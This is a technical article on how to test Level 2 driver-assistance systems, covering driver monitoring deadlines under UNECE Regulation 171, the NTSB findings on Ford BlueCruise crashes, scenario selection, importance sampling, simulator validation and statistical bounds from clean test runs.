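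Experts can also help decide what to measure. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues had eight professional driving assessors think aloud in a car that appeared to drive itself in real traffic jams. The assessors' comments can suggest what ordinary drivers might overlook, but because the assessors train driving examiners, they are a poor sample for estimating how many drivers would overlook it.

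A tester can use a simulator for errors that would be unacceptable on a road, such as a swerve towards an oncoming lorry, but drivers' reaction times in it may not match those on a road. Liang and colleagues compare the 2.72-second average from the literature with an average of 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, and warn that simulator and road results can differ substantially. The manufacturers' drivers were probably trained, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the simulator. A tester can measure the simulator's effect by running the same mild error in both settings with similar drivers. If drift distances differ as well as reaction times, the tester should not use the simulator to pass the car.

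Driver models are cheaper still, and a computer can run one through thousands of errors overnight. Wang and Zhou fitted one to 822 of their takeovers. It gives the driver's braking as

braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^(−0.22) × (c/s)

where v is the car's speed, s the gap and c the closing speed, in metres and seconds. A driver travelling at 30 m/s, 40 metres behind another vehicle and closing at 5 m/s, would brake at about 2.2 m/s². The formula includes a delay of 0.34 seconds, which Wang and Zhou caution against reading as a human reaction time. Tested on drivers it had not been fitted to, the model typically predicted the gap over the next five seconds to within 1.3 metres when it had the motion of the vehicle ahead, and 1.8 metres when it had to predict that too.

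That is accurate enough to help choose which errors to try on people. It is less suitable for deciding whether a car passes, because the formula describes an average response and the test depends on the slowest drivers. The model by Sun and colleagues can represent some of that variation if the tester lengthens its delay or makes its distance estimates less accurate, but the tester then needs data on how many real drivers are that slow.

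Wang and Zhou's recordings cannot supply all of that data because they include only drivers who took over. Any model fitted to them leaves out drivers who failed to notice the problem.

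## Testing whether the system notices an inattentive driver

Driver monitoring is the manufacturer's main way to make it more likely that the driver is watching when the policy makes a mistake. It helps little once the mistake has begun, because the first warning about averted eyes may take five seconds, and the sharp swerve in the earlier example took the car out of its lane in under one. Monitoring can make only long spells of inattention rarer. A driver who looks away for four seconds every minute never reaches the five-second limit but isn't watching the road for about 7% of the drive.

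### What the sensors measure

UNECE requires a DCAS to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Drivers count as "motorically disengaged" when they take their hands off the wheel, and as "visually disengaged" when their gaze or head points away from every area relevant to driving at that moment. The manufacturer specifies those areas, and might include a side mirror during a lane change, but may not include the dashboard.

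A torque sensor in the steering column picks up the small twists that a hand on the wheel produces. On a straight road a relaxed hand may produce almost none, so an attentive driver can get a warning. A capacitive sensor in the rim responds to touch instead, which avoids that problem but doesn't detect where the driver is looking.

To monitor the driver's eyes, the system films the face with an infrared camera, which works by night as well as by day. Software locates the eyes, estimates where they point and matches that direction to an area such as the windscreen or the touchscreen. Like the driving policy, this software is usually a trained neural network, and testing it is a smaller version of the same problem because nobody can list every combination of face, glasses and sunlight.

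Gaze direction also doesn't show how far away the driver is looking, so a camera may not be able to distinguish a glance at a phone from a glance at a lorry directly beyond it. The eyes turn inwards more to look at the phone. If the pupils are 6.5 cm apart, the two lines of sight meet at an angle of about 6 degrees for an object 60 cm away and less than a tenth of a degree for one 50 metres away. A camera could in principle use this difference to tell the two apart, but an error of a few degrees in each eye's measured direction would hide most of it.

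Even perfect gaze measurement would not show whether the driver is thinking about the road. Someone rehearsing an argument with their boss may look straight at traffic cones without noticing that the lane is closing. UNECE and ETSC agree that monitoring cannot directly detect this kind of inattention.

### How long the car may wait

The original text of Regulation 171 sets a deadline for each warning at speeds above 10 km/h. When the driver looks away, a request to look back must appear within 5 seconds. A stronger request, with a sound or vibration, must follow within another 3 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin a stopping manoeuvre at most 10 seconds after the stronger request:

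5 + 3 + 10 = 18 seconds

At 130 km/h, the car travels 650 metres in the 18 seconds before it starts to slow down. If it then slowed at 2 m/s², it would need another 326 metres to stop.

The sequence for hands is slower. The first request is due after 5 seconds, but the system may delay it by up to 5 more while it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road.

| Latest time since the driver disengaged | Eyes averted, original text | Hands off, original text | Eyes averted, hands-free at 130 km/h, 01 series |
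|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s with eyes on the road | 3.5 s |
| Stronger request | 8 s | 15 or 20 s | 6.5 s |
| Alert to take over the steering | 13 s | None specified | 11.5 s |
| Stopping manoeuvre begins | 18 s | 25 or 30 s | 16.5 s |
| Distance covered by then at 130 km/h | 650 m | 900 or 1,080 m | 600 m |

A manufacturer may warn sooner or skip stages. The delay can also be longer than the table shows, because the timer for averted eyes starts only when the system classifies the driver as disengaged. If that classification takes a second, the worst-case delay is 19 seconds.

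The last column comes from the 01 series, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published in September 2025. When a system withholds hands-on requests, as this version allows on highways at up to 130 km/h, the deadline for the first eyes-on request gets shorter above 60 km/h, where v is the speed in km/h:

deadline = 5 − 1.5 × (v − 60) / 70

At 95 km/h the deadline is 4.25 seconds. The later steps have not changed, so at 130 km/h the whole sequence is 1.5 seconds, or 54 metres, shorter than before. That seems a small gain for dropping the hands-on request, which could prompt a driver the camera had wrongly classified as attentive.

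The 01 series partly makes up for this by requiring a check for a fixed stare. If the driver's gaze has not moved for a significant time, the system must issue an eyes-on request, but the manufacturer decides what counts as significant.

It also changes the penalty for persistent inattention. Under the original text, the manufacturer must be able to block the system for the rest of the trip, at least after more than one stopping manoeuvre. The 01 series requires a block of at least 30 minutes, starting after one stopping manoeuvre, after at most two alerts to take over the steering, or after at most three stronger requests within half an hour.

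### Repeated short glances

All these deadlines are set for a driver who looks away once and keeps looking away. But a driver entering a destination on a touchscreen looks down, up and down again. UNECE lets the system treat the driver as engaged once their eyes have returned to a relevant area for "a sufficient duration", which may be as short as 200 milliseconds.

If a driver repeatedly looks down for 3 seconds and up for 1, a timer that restarts at every glance at the road never gets past 3 seconds. No request appears, although the driver spends 75% of the time looking down. If the timer instead counts up while the eyes are away and down at the same rate when they return, it reaches 3 seconds at the end of the first look down, falls to 2 when the driver looks up, and reaches 5 at the end of the second look down, 7 seconds after the first began.

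UNECE requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances but sets no figures for it. The 01 series adds one firm rule, which requires a new eyes-on request immediately if the driver looks back after a request and then looks away for at least one second within the next two seconds. This rule doesn't apply to the driver described above, because that driver never triggers the first request.

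Two fatal crashes in the United States involved weaknesses of this kind. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system. In February 2024, one of the Fords hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later, the other hit stopped cars at 72.4 mph in roadworks in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph, and killed two people. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered before impact. In both cases, a vehicle in front of the Ford had swerved out of the way moments earlier.

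The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that brief glances at the road reset Ford's distraction timer, so the monitoring did not effectively reduce distraction (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, findings adopted 31 March 2026). The San Antonio driver, who was probably using the navigation screen, repeatedly looked away and looked back too briefly to detect the Honda. In Philadelphia, the monitor could not distinguish the road from an object in the same line of sight, so the driver could have used her phone without getting a warning.

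The NTSB found that the drivers in both cases relied too much on the automation. It also found that the cars' automatic braking probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at night and at motorway speed, which left the driver as the only protection.

Two crashes are too few to show how often the monitor fails, and the Philadelphia driver was also speeding and impaired by alcohol. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that Ford told Reuters it would seriously consider the recommendations, and pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired. Ford's point is fair for the Philadelphia crash, but it doesn't address the finding about the timer, which rests mainly on the other crash.

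In letters of 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to make the driver monitors in its new vehicles warn about short distractions that add up over a long period, and distinguish glances at the road from attention to objects between the driver and the road. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car capable of Level 2 driving.

### Running the test

The international standards body ISO published *Road vehicles*, a technical specification on driver readiness at Level 2, in October 2025. It offers background and high-level guidance, so the tester still has to decide the details.

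The tester first needs a record of the driver's behavior that doesn't come from the car's own monitor. Recorded prompts can tell the driver when to look at the touchscreen and when to look back at the road, while a second camera films their face. Two people then label the film without access to the car's warnings. A safety driver with extra pedals has to watch the road, and tests in which the driver closes their eyes should take place on a closed track.

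The test drivers should vary in anything that might affect the camera's view, including height, seating position, skin tone, eye shape, facial hair and head coverings. Testers should report results separately for each driver. If 20 drivers do 30 trials each and the monitor misses 30 of the 600, the miss rate is 5%. But all 30 misses may come from one woman whose glasses reflect the infrared light, and the monitor would miss her inattention on every trip.

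Each driver repeats the trials in daylight, in low sun, at night and in the flickering shade of trees, with no glasses, clear glasses and sunglasses. The behaviours should include at least these five:

- looking at a phone held low
- using the touchscreen
- turning towards a passenger
- closing the eyes
- looking at the road while counting backwards in sevens

Four lighting conditions, three types of eyewear and five behaviours make 60 combinations. Testing each combination three times, at 30 seconds per trial, takes 90 minutes per driver.

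The monitor will probably miss most of the drivers who are counting. This would not breach Regulation 171, but the tester should report it because it gives some idea of how much inattention the camera cannot detect.

Flickering light could falsely satisfy the 200-millisecond rule. At 30 frames a second, 200 milliseconds is only six frames. If a patch of sunlight makes the software misread six frames in a row as eyes on the road, the timer may restart while the driver is still looking down. The log should therefore contain the monitor's frame-by-frame classification as well as the time of each warning.

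The tester should time the warnings at several speeds, particularly in a car approved under the 01 series, where the first deadline changes with speed. The trials should also include repeated short glances, such as looking down for 3 seconds and up for 1 second, over a full minute. Since UNECE gives no limit for these patterns, the manufacturer should state one before the test.

### Missed drivers and false alarms

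A monitor that warned continuously would miss nobody, so the test must also count warnings given to attentive drivers. Say the software gives each six-second stretch of driving a distraction score. Attentive stretches average 30 with a standard deviation of 10, inattentive ones average 60 with a standard deviation of 15, and both follow a bell curve. An hour has 600 stretches, and the driver is inattentive in 30 of them. (All these figures are invented.)

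| Score that triggers a warning | Inattentive stretches missed, out of 30 | False warnings per hour | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 90 | 77% |
| 50 | 8 | 13 | 37% |
| 55 | 11 | 4 | 16% |

Raising the threshold from 40 to 55 removes nearly all the false warnings, but the system then misses four times as many inattentive stretches. False warnings also affect safety, because a driver who hears 13 an hour may stop responding to any warning. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to set the threshold high, since customers notice false warnings but seldom notice missed ones.

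Averaging more scores can reduce both errors, but it delays the warning. With a threshold of 45, the monitor raises false alarms in 6.7% of attentive stretches and misses 16% of inattentive ones. If it averages two consecutive scores whose errors are independent, those figures fall to 1.7% and 8%, but the driver has been inattentive for 12 seconds by the time the warning comes. At 130 km/h on a highway, that would be well past the 3.5-second deadline.

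The tester should set a limit for each of the two error rates before the first trial, then ask for the scores themselves and calculate both rates at every threshold. The manufacturer should also have to use the same threshold in the cars it sells.

### Drivers filmed asleep

Sleep should be easier to detect than a wandering mind, but the rules on it are not entirely clear. Regulation 171 defines visual disengagement by gaze and head posture and does not mention closed eyes, so the tester has to check how the system treats them. A separate clause requires a strategy for drivers who have given no input for a long time, and gives a drowsiness check as an example.

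UNECE's *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) records that countries voted 35 to 0 for Regulation 182, a new regulation on drowsiness warnings. The carmakers' association OICA opposes adding a requirement to detect microsleeps (sleep lasting a few seconds) in the next series of amendments. OICA considers the science too immature, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A car at 130 km/h travels 108 metres during a three-second microsleep.

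In September 2026, US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transportation secretary about Tesla drivers sleeping while using FSD, the company's supervised driving system. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that an NBC News investigation prompted the letter. The investigation found 43 videos of Tesla owners at the wheel, 17 of them posted in 2026, and 13 citations issued to drivers in California. The headline describes all 43 drivers as asleep, but the article describes them as asleep "or otherwise distracted".

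The videos are good evidence that some drivers sleep with the system on. They cannot show how common this is, because nobody knows how many drives went unfilmed and people post striking footage. A short clip also may not show how well the monitor worked. A driver's eyes could be closed for ten seconds even in a car that meets the European deadlines, which allow 18 seconds before the car must start to stop. To judge the monitor, an investigator would need the car's log of warnings for the minutes before and after the clip.

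According to Tesla's manual, the driver stays responsible and the car tracks the driver's eyes, head movement and steering input. Some owners deliberately evade this monitoring, as Popa also reports. UNECE requires manufacturers to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and evasion has had so much publicity that a manufacturer could hardly call it unforeseeable. An approval authority can test the system against known evasion methods without publishing them.

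Krishnamoorthi also objects to a message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. His objection is reasonable, because a tired driver could take the message as advice to rely on the system more. Under Regulation 171, a warning must guide the driver towards the action required, so testers should examine what the warnings say as well as when they appear.

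The Dutch authority RDW says Tesla's system, whose approval in Europe is in dispute, tracks the driver's eyes and assesses whether the hands are "available" to take the wheel, according to ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*. Persistent inattention leads to warnings and then a temporary lock-out. Available hands are harder to define than hands on the wheel, so a tester would need to know which positions count as available.

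### Whether monitoring keeps drivers attentive

One owner in Popa's account said of sleeping at the wheel that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away". UNECE warns about this kind of overreliance, so driver monitoring may need to improve as the driving policy does. ETSC argues that monitoring can reduce overreliance but not eliminate it.

Studies of drivers give some support to that view. In the last two weeks of a four-week study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers were more likely to handle and look at something else, or to have their hands off the wheel, when the system was on than when they were driving manually. Two groups of drivers became more distracted over the four weeks, and a third was highly distracted throughout. The study compared use of the system with manual driving, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the car's warnings.

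Test-track experiments with 106 drivers tested reminders more directly. After 30 minutes of supervising highly reliable automation, the drivers saw the car ahead pull out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, much as happened in the two Ford crashes. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the path and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers who could have passed a check of hands and eyes still drove into the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to respond to it.

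A manufacturer that claims monitoring keeps drivers engaged should measure how they respond to hazards as well as where they look. It could lend cars to ordinary drivers for a couple of months, record them with an independent camera, and expose each driver to a surprise hazard on a closed track at the end. Half the drivers would have the production monitor and half a stricter one. If both groups watched the road equally but one braked later, gaze data alone would not have shown the difference.

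## Choosing the scenarios to test

Override, reaction time and driver monitoring can each pass a separate test, but in traffic they have to work together. For example, the policy may start to change lanes because it has not detected a motorcycle coming up from behind, and the driver may see the motorcycle and steer back. Whether the car hits the motorcycle depends on what the rider, the policy and the driver all do. This event has too many versions to run them all, so the tester has to choose among them.

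### From a description to one run

Scenario-based testing starts from a described traffic situation instead of a number of miles to drive. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a research project called PEGASUS introduced the approach because testing highly automated cars by distance was impractical. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) lists four levels of description:

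- A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, such as the one above.
- An abstract scenario puts the same description in a form that a computer can read. It might state that the motorcycle is in the next lane, behind the car and faster than it.
- A logical scenario gives every quantity a range.
- A concrete scenario gives every quantity one value, so a tester can run it.

The table shows a logical scenario and one concrete scenario taken from it. The figures are invented.

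| Source | Parameter | Range | One run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Distance from the car's rear bumper back to the motorcycle | 0 to 50 m | 12 m |
| Traffic | Speed at which the motorcycle is catching up | 0 to 15 m/s | 6 m/s |
| Traffic | Distance from the lane line to the middle of the motorcycle | 0.5 to 3 m | 1 m |
| Policy | Speed of the car | 20 to 36 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Policy | Sideways acceleration in the lane change | 0.2 to 1.5 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² |
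| Policy | Time between the indicator and the first sideways movement | 0 to 5 s | 3 s |
| Driver | Time between the first sideways movement and the correction | 0.4 to 3 s | 1.5 s |
| Driver | Sideways acceleration of the correction | 1 to 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

With the same car and lane as in the earlier swerve example, the car starts 0.67 metres from the line. If the handlebars stick out 0.4 metres, they are another 0.6 metres beyond it, so the car can drift 1.27 metres before it touches them. For a lane change with sideways acceleration *a*, a driver who reacts after *r* seconds and a correction of strength *b*, the car drifts

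½ × a × r² × (1 + a/b)

In the run shown, the driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and the car drifts 0.88 metres. It crosses the line but misses the motorcycle by 39 centimetres. If the driver reacts after 2 seconds instead, the car drifts 1.56 metres. By then the motorcycle has closed the 12-metre gap and is beside the car, so the car hits it.

The tester can produce the policy's mistake in two ways. One is to inject a false lane change command after the policy's output, as in the tests of drivers' reactions. These runs show what happens once the error has begun. The other is to let the policy drive with a real or simulated motorcycle behind it and record how often it pulls out. A risk estimate needs both:

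P(collision) = P(policy pulls out) × P(collision | policy pulls out)

### Why the tester can't run everything

Testing ten values for each of the eight parameters would take 10^8, or 100 million, runs. At 30 seconds each, these would take 95 years on a test track, or 35 days on 1,000 simulators. Adding four more parameters, such as road curvature and rainfall, would raise the simulator time to about 950 years.

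*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a far smaller set. It places tests at the ends of each range and at any value in between where safety is likely to change, then adds enough runs to include every combination of values for any two or three influential parameters. The set is smaller because each run covers one combination for every pair of parameters. With eight parameters at ten values each, between 100 and 121 runs can cover all pairs, and between 1,000 and 1,331 can cover all groups of three.

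The tester could then report 100% coverage of pairs and still miss the collision above, which requires a combination of three values: a late reaction, a certain distance and a certain closing speed. If only one of the 1,000 combinations of those values led to a collision, a set of 121 runs would have at most a 12% chance of including it.

The method also needs fewer runs when one condition is known to be at least as hard as another. The tester can use this shortcut for the car's motion, where lower friction is always at least as demanding as higher friction. The shortcut doesn't work for what the policy detects, because a wet road also changes the camera images. A learned policy could detect the motorcycle in heavy rain and miss it in drizzle with the sun shining off the tarmac.

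Nobody has a general rule for how much coverage is enough. *A Graph-based Framework* reports that methods for selecting parameter values lack a systematic way to determine meaningful coverage. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk for assisted and automated driving* (2025) finds that more research is also needed to identify which categories of scenario a complete risk assessment requires. A tester may fully cover the motorcycle scenario but have no scenario for a mattress falling off a van.

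### Expert catalogues

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, recommends that testers decide which safety claim the tests should support before they choose scenarios, so that the choice isn't arbitrary. It also recommends recording each scenario's source, realism, expected behaviour and purpose. For the motorcycle, the claim might be that an attentive driver can correct an unwanted lane change at any legal speed. A run in which the policy detects the motorcycle and stays in its lane would be a good result for the policy, but it wouldn't support this claim because the driver had nothing to correct.

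Experts can supply scenarios that are rare in recordings. A motorcycle instructor would probably suggest a rider travelling between two lanes of slow traffic, where the handlebars may be centimetres from the lane line. If the car passes all 200 scenarios in a catalogue, the tester knows that it handled those 200 as run. The tester cannot estimate a failure rate from this result, because the experts did not choose scenarios in proportion to how often they happen.

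The UN working party has so far not offered a common list of test scenarios. Its workshop discussed how countries could share information but explicitly excluded creating a catalogue or developing scenarios for regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report of the GRVA workshop on scenarios*.

### Crash and takeover records

A crash report proves that a combination of circumstances can happen, however unlikely it seemed. Takeover records are more plentiful and can show what the car's signals were missing when the driver took over, as some of Wang and Zhou's records did.

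A takeover hides what the policy would have done next. If the driver takes over to avoid a motorcycle, for example, the recording can't show whether the policy would have noticed it half a second later. The tester can rebuild the scene in a simulator and run it without the takeover, then again with drivers who react more slowly.

Testers can calculate a rate from records only if they know how far the cars drove, and that rate applies only to the policy and drivers in those cars. A new policy may avoid every recorded mistake but make different ones.

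### Random and importance sampling

Random sampling draws each run from the distribution of real traffic. If 10% of motorcycles catch up at more than 10 m/s, the motorcycle should do so in about 10% of the runs. The share of runs that end in a collision is then an estimate of the real collision probability for the scenario and range sampled.

The tester also has to preserve the correlations between parameters. A driver who has seen the indicator for 3 seconds will probably react sooner than one who had no notice, so drawing notice time and reaction time independently would produce too many slow reactions after long notice. The main weakness of random sampling is that it needs many runs to find rare failures. If one lane change in 10,000 ends in a collision, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 random runs will include no collisions.

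Importance sampling deliberately picks dangerous cases more often and corrects for this afterwards. Let f be the probability of a case in real traffic and g its probability in the test. Each run gets the weight

w = f / g

With n runs, and c equal to 1 for a run that ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, the estimated probability of a collision is

(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / n

Say 1% of real drivers are slow to react, but the tester makes half of 1,000 simulated drivers slow. A slow driver has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and a quick one has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. If 40 of the slow drivers collide and none of the quick ones do, the estimate is

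40 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0008

or 8 collisions in 10,000 lane changes. Random sampling would have included only about 10 slow drivers in 1,000 runs, with an average of 0.8 collisions, so the tester would often have seen nothing.

The estimate is sensitive to single collisions among quick drivers and to the assumed share of slow drivers. If one of the 500 quick drivers had collided, the estimate would have risen from 0.0008 to about 0.0028, because that run has as much weight as 99 runs with slow drivers. The tester should therefore not neglect cases that seem safe. If 3% of real drivers are slow, rather than 1%, the true figure is roughly three times as high.

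The second problem is worse for a learned policy. Researchers can measure how quickly people react, but nobody knows how often a dark motorcycle appears in low sun behind a car with a dirty rear camera. Researchers therefore have to guess how much weight to give such a run, which makes any failure rate that depends on that weight a guess too.

The collision probability in the example also applies only after the policy has pulled out. If the policy pulls out once every 100,000 kilometres, there would be one collision every 125 million kilometres. A policy that pulled out ten times as often would have ten times as many collisions, even if the injected lane changes gave identical results.

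### Searching for failures

A search uses the result of each run to choose the next. The tester first needs a score for how close a run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between the car and the motorcycle. In the run from the table, that gap is 39 centimetres. The search tries a reaction time of 1.7 seconds, and the gap shrinks to 14 centimetres. When it raises the reaction time again, to 1.9 seconds, the car hits the motorcycle, so the search has found in three runs a collision that thousands of random runs might have missed.

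One collision proves that the failure exists, at least in the simulator, and a tester can confirm it by repeating the run on a track with a soft target. But the failure may not matter much, because a search that can use any values may find a collision that depends on an unlikely combination, such as a driver who waits 3 seconds, a rider who never brakes and a closing speed of 15 m/s. The tester needs to check that the failure is plausible before asking the manufacturer to redesign the car.

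A search that finds no failures does not provide a failure rate, because its runs were selected for looking dangerous and do not represent ordinary traffic. It can also miss failures. If the motorcycle starts 40 metres behind, it takes 6.7 seconds to arrive, and by then the car is back in its lane. The smallest gap is then 1.27 metres for every reaction time from 0.4 to 3 seconds. A search that starts at 40 metres and varies only the reaction time will stop because no change reduces the gap, even though some runs with the motorcycle starting at 12 metres end in a collision.

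To reduce this risk, the tester can start the search from many random points and vary several parameters together. The tester should report how many runs the search used and which ranges it covered. Even 10 million runs without a collision leave untested values between the tested ones. Ruling out failures at those values takes a mathematical proof, which is possible only for some parts of the system.

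Testers can use the failures found by search to decide where importance sampling should put its extra runs. For example, a search might show that late reactions are dangerous when a motorcycle is about 12 metres behind. Importance sampling can then estimate how much those cases add to the overall risk.

### Base and extended tests in Regulation 171

Annex 4 of Regulation 171 contains the physical tests for a driver control assistance system. The manufacturer first declares what the system can do, such as the highest speed at which it can avoid a stationary vehicle without help from the driver. UNECE accepts a declared capability if the manufacturer supplies evidence that the system shows the required behaviour in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. The authority then chooses specific values and checks the declaration in a base test.

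Extended tests vary the conditions. Those for a stationary vehicle include using another type of vehicle and placing it further to one side. The pass condition is less exact and requires that the system not "unreasonably switch its control strategy". The authority may also combine several variations in one test. That saves time, but if the car brakes late for a lorry parked at an angle, the run does not show whether the lorry or the angle caused the late braking.

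The lane change tests resemble the motorcycle scenario. In the base test for a driver-requested lane change, the car moves 3.5 metres sideways into the next lane while following a slower vehicle. The extended tests add traffic in the target lane, different road users approaching from behind, a vehicle alongside, and another vehicle starting to move into the same space. The manufacturer must also declare the distance at which the system can respond to a motorcycle behind, ahead and to the side. An authority could easily include the motorcycle scenario from the table, using a mass-produced motorcycle or a standard test target.

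In these tests, though, the system is expected to handle the situation correctly. If it pulls out in front of the motorcycle, it fails, and the driver's response is not part of the result. The ban on corrective steering is sensible, because a good driver could otherwise correct a bad policy's mistakes and allow it to pass.

Annex 4 leaves override and controllability to the audit and to agreed scenarios, so it contains no fixed procedure in which the policy makes a mistake and a driver corrects it. UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024) keeps both the ban on corrective steering and this treatment of override. The 02 series seems to have more tests, because a summary on GlobalAutoRegs numbers them up to 4.2.5.2.20, while the original stops at 4.2.5.2.15. Tests of the system's own behaviour would not provide the missing procedure, so a tester working with the 02 series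 should check whether any of its tests involves a correction by the driver.

The authority can fill the gap itself, because Annex 4 is a minimum set and the authority may add tests. It may also induce errors artificially to test how the system copes with failures, and the audit form has a space for simulated faults. The controllability requirement covers the system's control actions generally and gives faults as only one example. It therefore applies to a policy that overlooks a motorcycle, even though a manufacturer might object that this is not a fault in the usual sense because every component is working. The simplest course is for the authority and the manufacturer to agree on the unwanted lane change as the scenario for override and controllability.

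The drive on public roads cannot replace that test. The drive must include difficult conditions such as tight bends and changing visibility, but it need not be long enough to cover safety-critical or failure-related scenarios. No responsible tester would try to create this scenario among real motorcyclists.

### Whether the simulator can be trusted

A manufacturer may use virtual tests to show variations of a physical test if the authority agrees. Regulation 171 recommends judging a simulator by what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its software is correct, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the purpose. Most of this guidance is worded as what a manufacturer "should" do, so an authority has to decide which parts to require.

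The simulator must first let the policy's actions affect what happens next. In open-loop testing, the policy receives recorded images and testers compare its planned path with the human driver's, but the car in the recording never follows the plan. Guan and colleagues conclude that scores based on the distance between the two paths are limited evidence of safe driving. For example, two hypothetical policies could be scored over 1,000 moments. The first is always 20 centimetres from the human path. The second is 10 centimetres away at 999 moments, but at the remaining one it plans to move 1.75 metres towards the motorcycle. The second policy gets the better score because its average error is only 10.2 centimetres.

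A driver's correction can only be tested in a closed loop, where each steering movement changes the next image. Closed-loop tests also reveal problems that don't show up in a single overall score, such as the collisions at complex intersections in *OpenLongTail*.

Whether the policy overlooks the motorcycle may also depend on glare, blur or a few dark pixels, so a simulator that draws every motorcycle sharply will make the policy look better than it is. Some newer simulators use a neural network to generate the camera images as the scene unfolds. These images can look very realistic, but the network may have learned little about unusual scenes, and a small motorcycle could fade away between frames. Guan and colleagues list validating such models among the field's open problems.

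A tester can compare simulated images with real ones by their effect on the policy. On a track, a person drives the car while the policy runs without controlling it, and a motorcycle approaches from behind 200 times. The tester then repeats the same approaches in the simulator. If the policy plans to pull out six times on the track and once in the simulator, the simulator is too easy. If it plans to pull out six times in both, but during different approaches, the simulator has matched the rate without reproducing the causes.

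Other road users have to react to the car, but not too well. In the example, the motorcycle closes at 6 m/s from 12 metres. A simulated rider who brakes at 6 m/s² one second after the car starts to move sideways will stay 3 metres behind it, so the car will not hit the motorcycle at that point even if the driver never corrects the lane change. A rider who takes 1.75 seconds to brake ends up beside the car. If every simulated rider reacts within one second, the results will depend more on the riders than on the car.

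The simulated driver should also reproduce the spread of reaction times among real drivers, and should sometimes steer too late or too much. With the other values in the table fixed, the car hits the motorcycle if the driver takes longer than about 1.8 seconds to react. If 5% of drivers take longer than that, 5% of runs will end in a collision, but a simulated driver that always reacts after 1.5 seconds will never produce one.

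Finally, the tester runs the same concrete scenarios in the simulator and on the track, using scenarios that the developers did not use to adjust the simulator. UNECE suggests comparing positions, speeds, accelerations, time-to-collision and the moment when braking begins. Suppose that in 20 such pairs the simulated car drifts 12 centimetres less than the real one on average, with a standard deviation of 8 centimetres. Allowing for the average and two standard deviations, the tester should require a gap of at least

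12 + 2 × 8 = 28 cm

in the simulator. The run with 39 centimetres to spare still passes, but the one with 14 does not. The pairs should include some close to the predicted collisions, because a simulator that is accurate in gentle lane changes may be wrong in hard corrections, when the tyres are near their limit.

If a simulator uses random numbers, the tester must also be able to repeat a run exactly. Otherwise a collision found once in a million runs may never appear again for anyone to investigate.

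### Tuning to known tests

Many of the test values in Regulation 171 are public. In one base test, the car travels at 120 km/h while a vehicle at 70 km/h moves into its lane with a sideways acceleration of 1.5 m/s². A developer could produce thousands of training examples of exactly this event. The policy might then handle it correctly but still brake too late for a vehicle that moves in at 55 km/h.

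If engineers run the same 100 scenarios every week and retrain the policy after each failure, those scenarios gradually become part of its training, even if nobody is being dishonest. The policy will probably pass all of them in the end, but that result will provide little evidence of how it performs in other scenarios.

Withheld scenarios can reveal whether a policy has been tuned to the scenarios the manufacturer knows. The tester draws 200 concrete scenarios from the same ranges, splits them at random and gives the manufacturer only half. The split is random because a policy would do worse on a harder withheld half even without tuning. A policy that passes 98 of the 100 known scenarios and 81 of the 100 withheld ones has very probably been tuned to the known set. With smaller sets, a similar gap can more easily be due to chance. If a policy passes all 20 known scenarios and 17 of 20 withheld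 ones, chance alone would put all three failures in the withheld half about 12% of the time.

A withheld scenario is useful only until the manufacturer learns what it contains. An authority could report just the number of failures, but if the car has driven into a motorcycle, the engineers need the details to fix the cause. The authority should then give the manufacturer that scenario and replace it with a new one.

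The authority needs to agree the override scenario with the manufacturer, but it can keep the concrete parameter values secret until the day of the test. The two sides can agree in advance on the logical scenario, which includes the unwanted lane change, the approaching motorcycle and the range for each parameter.

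## Calculating what passed tests and test miles show

If a car completes every withheld run of the motorcycle scenario without a collision, it may be safe in that scenario, or it may fail occasionally and have been lucky. Testers can calculate how often a car could fail and still produce that result.

### The bound for clean runs

Let p be the probability that a run ends in failure. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the tester finds the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

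(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher failure rate would produce a record with no failures less than 5% of the time, so the tester rules it out. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is lower, because that probability would also depend on what the tester believed about the car before the test.

For more than about 20 runs, 3/n is a good approximation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

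| Clean runs | Excludes failure rates above | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 150% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 29 | 10% | 10% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

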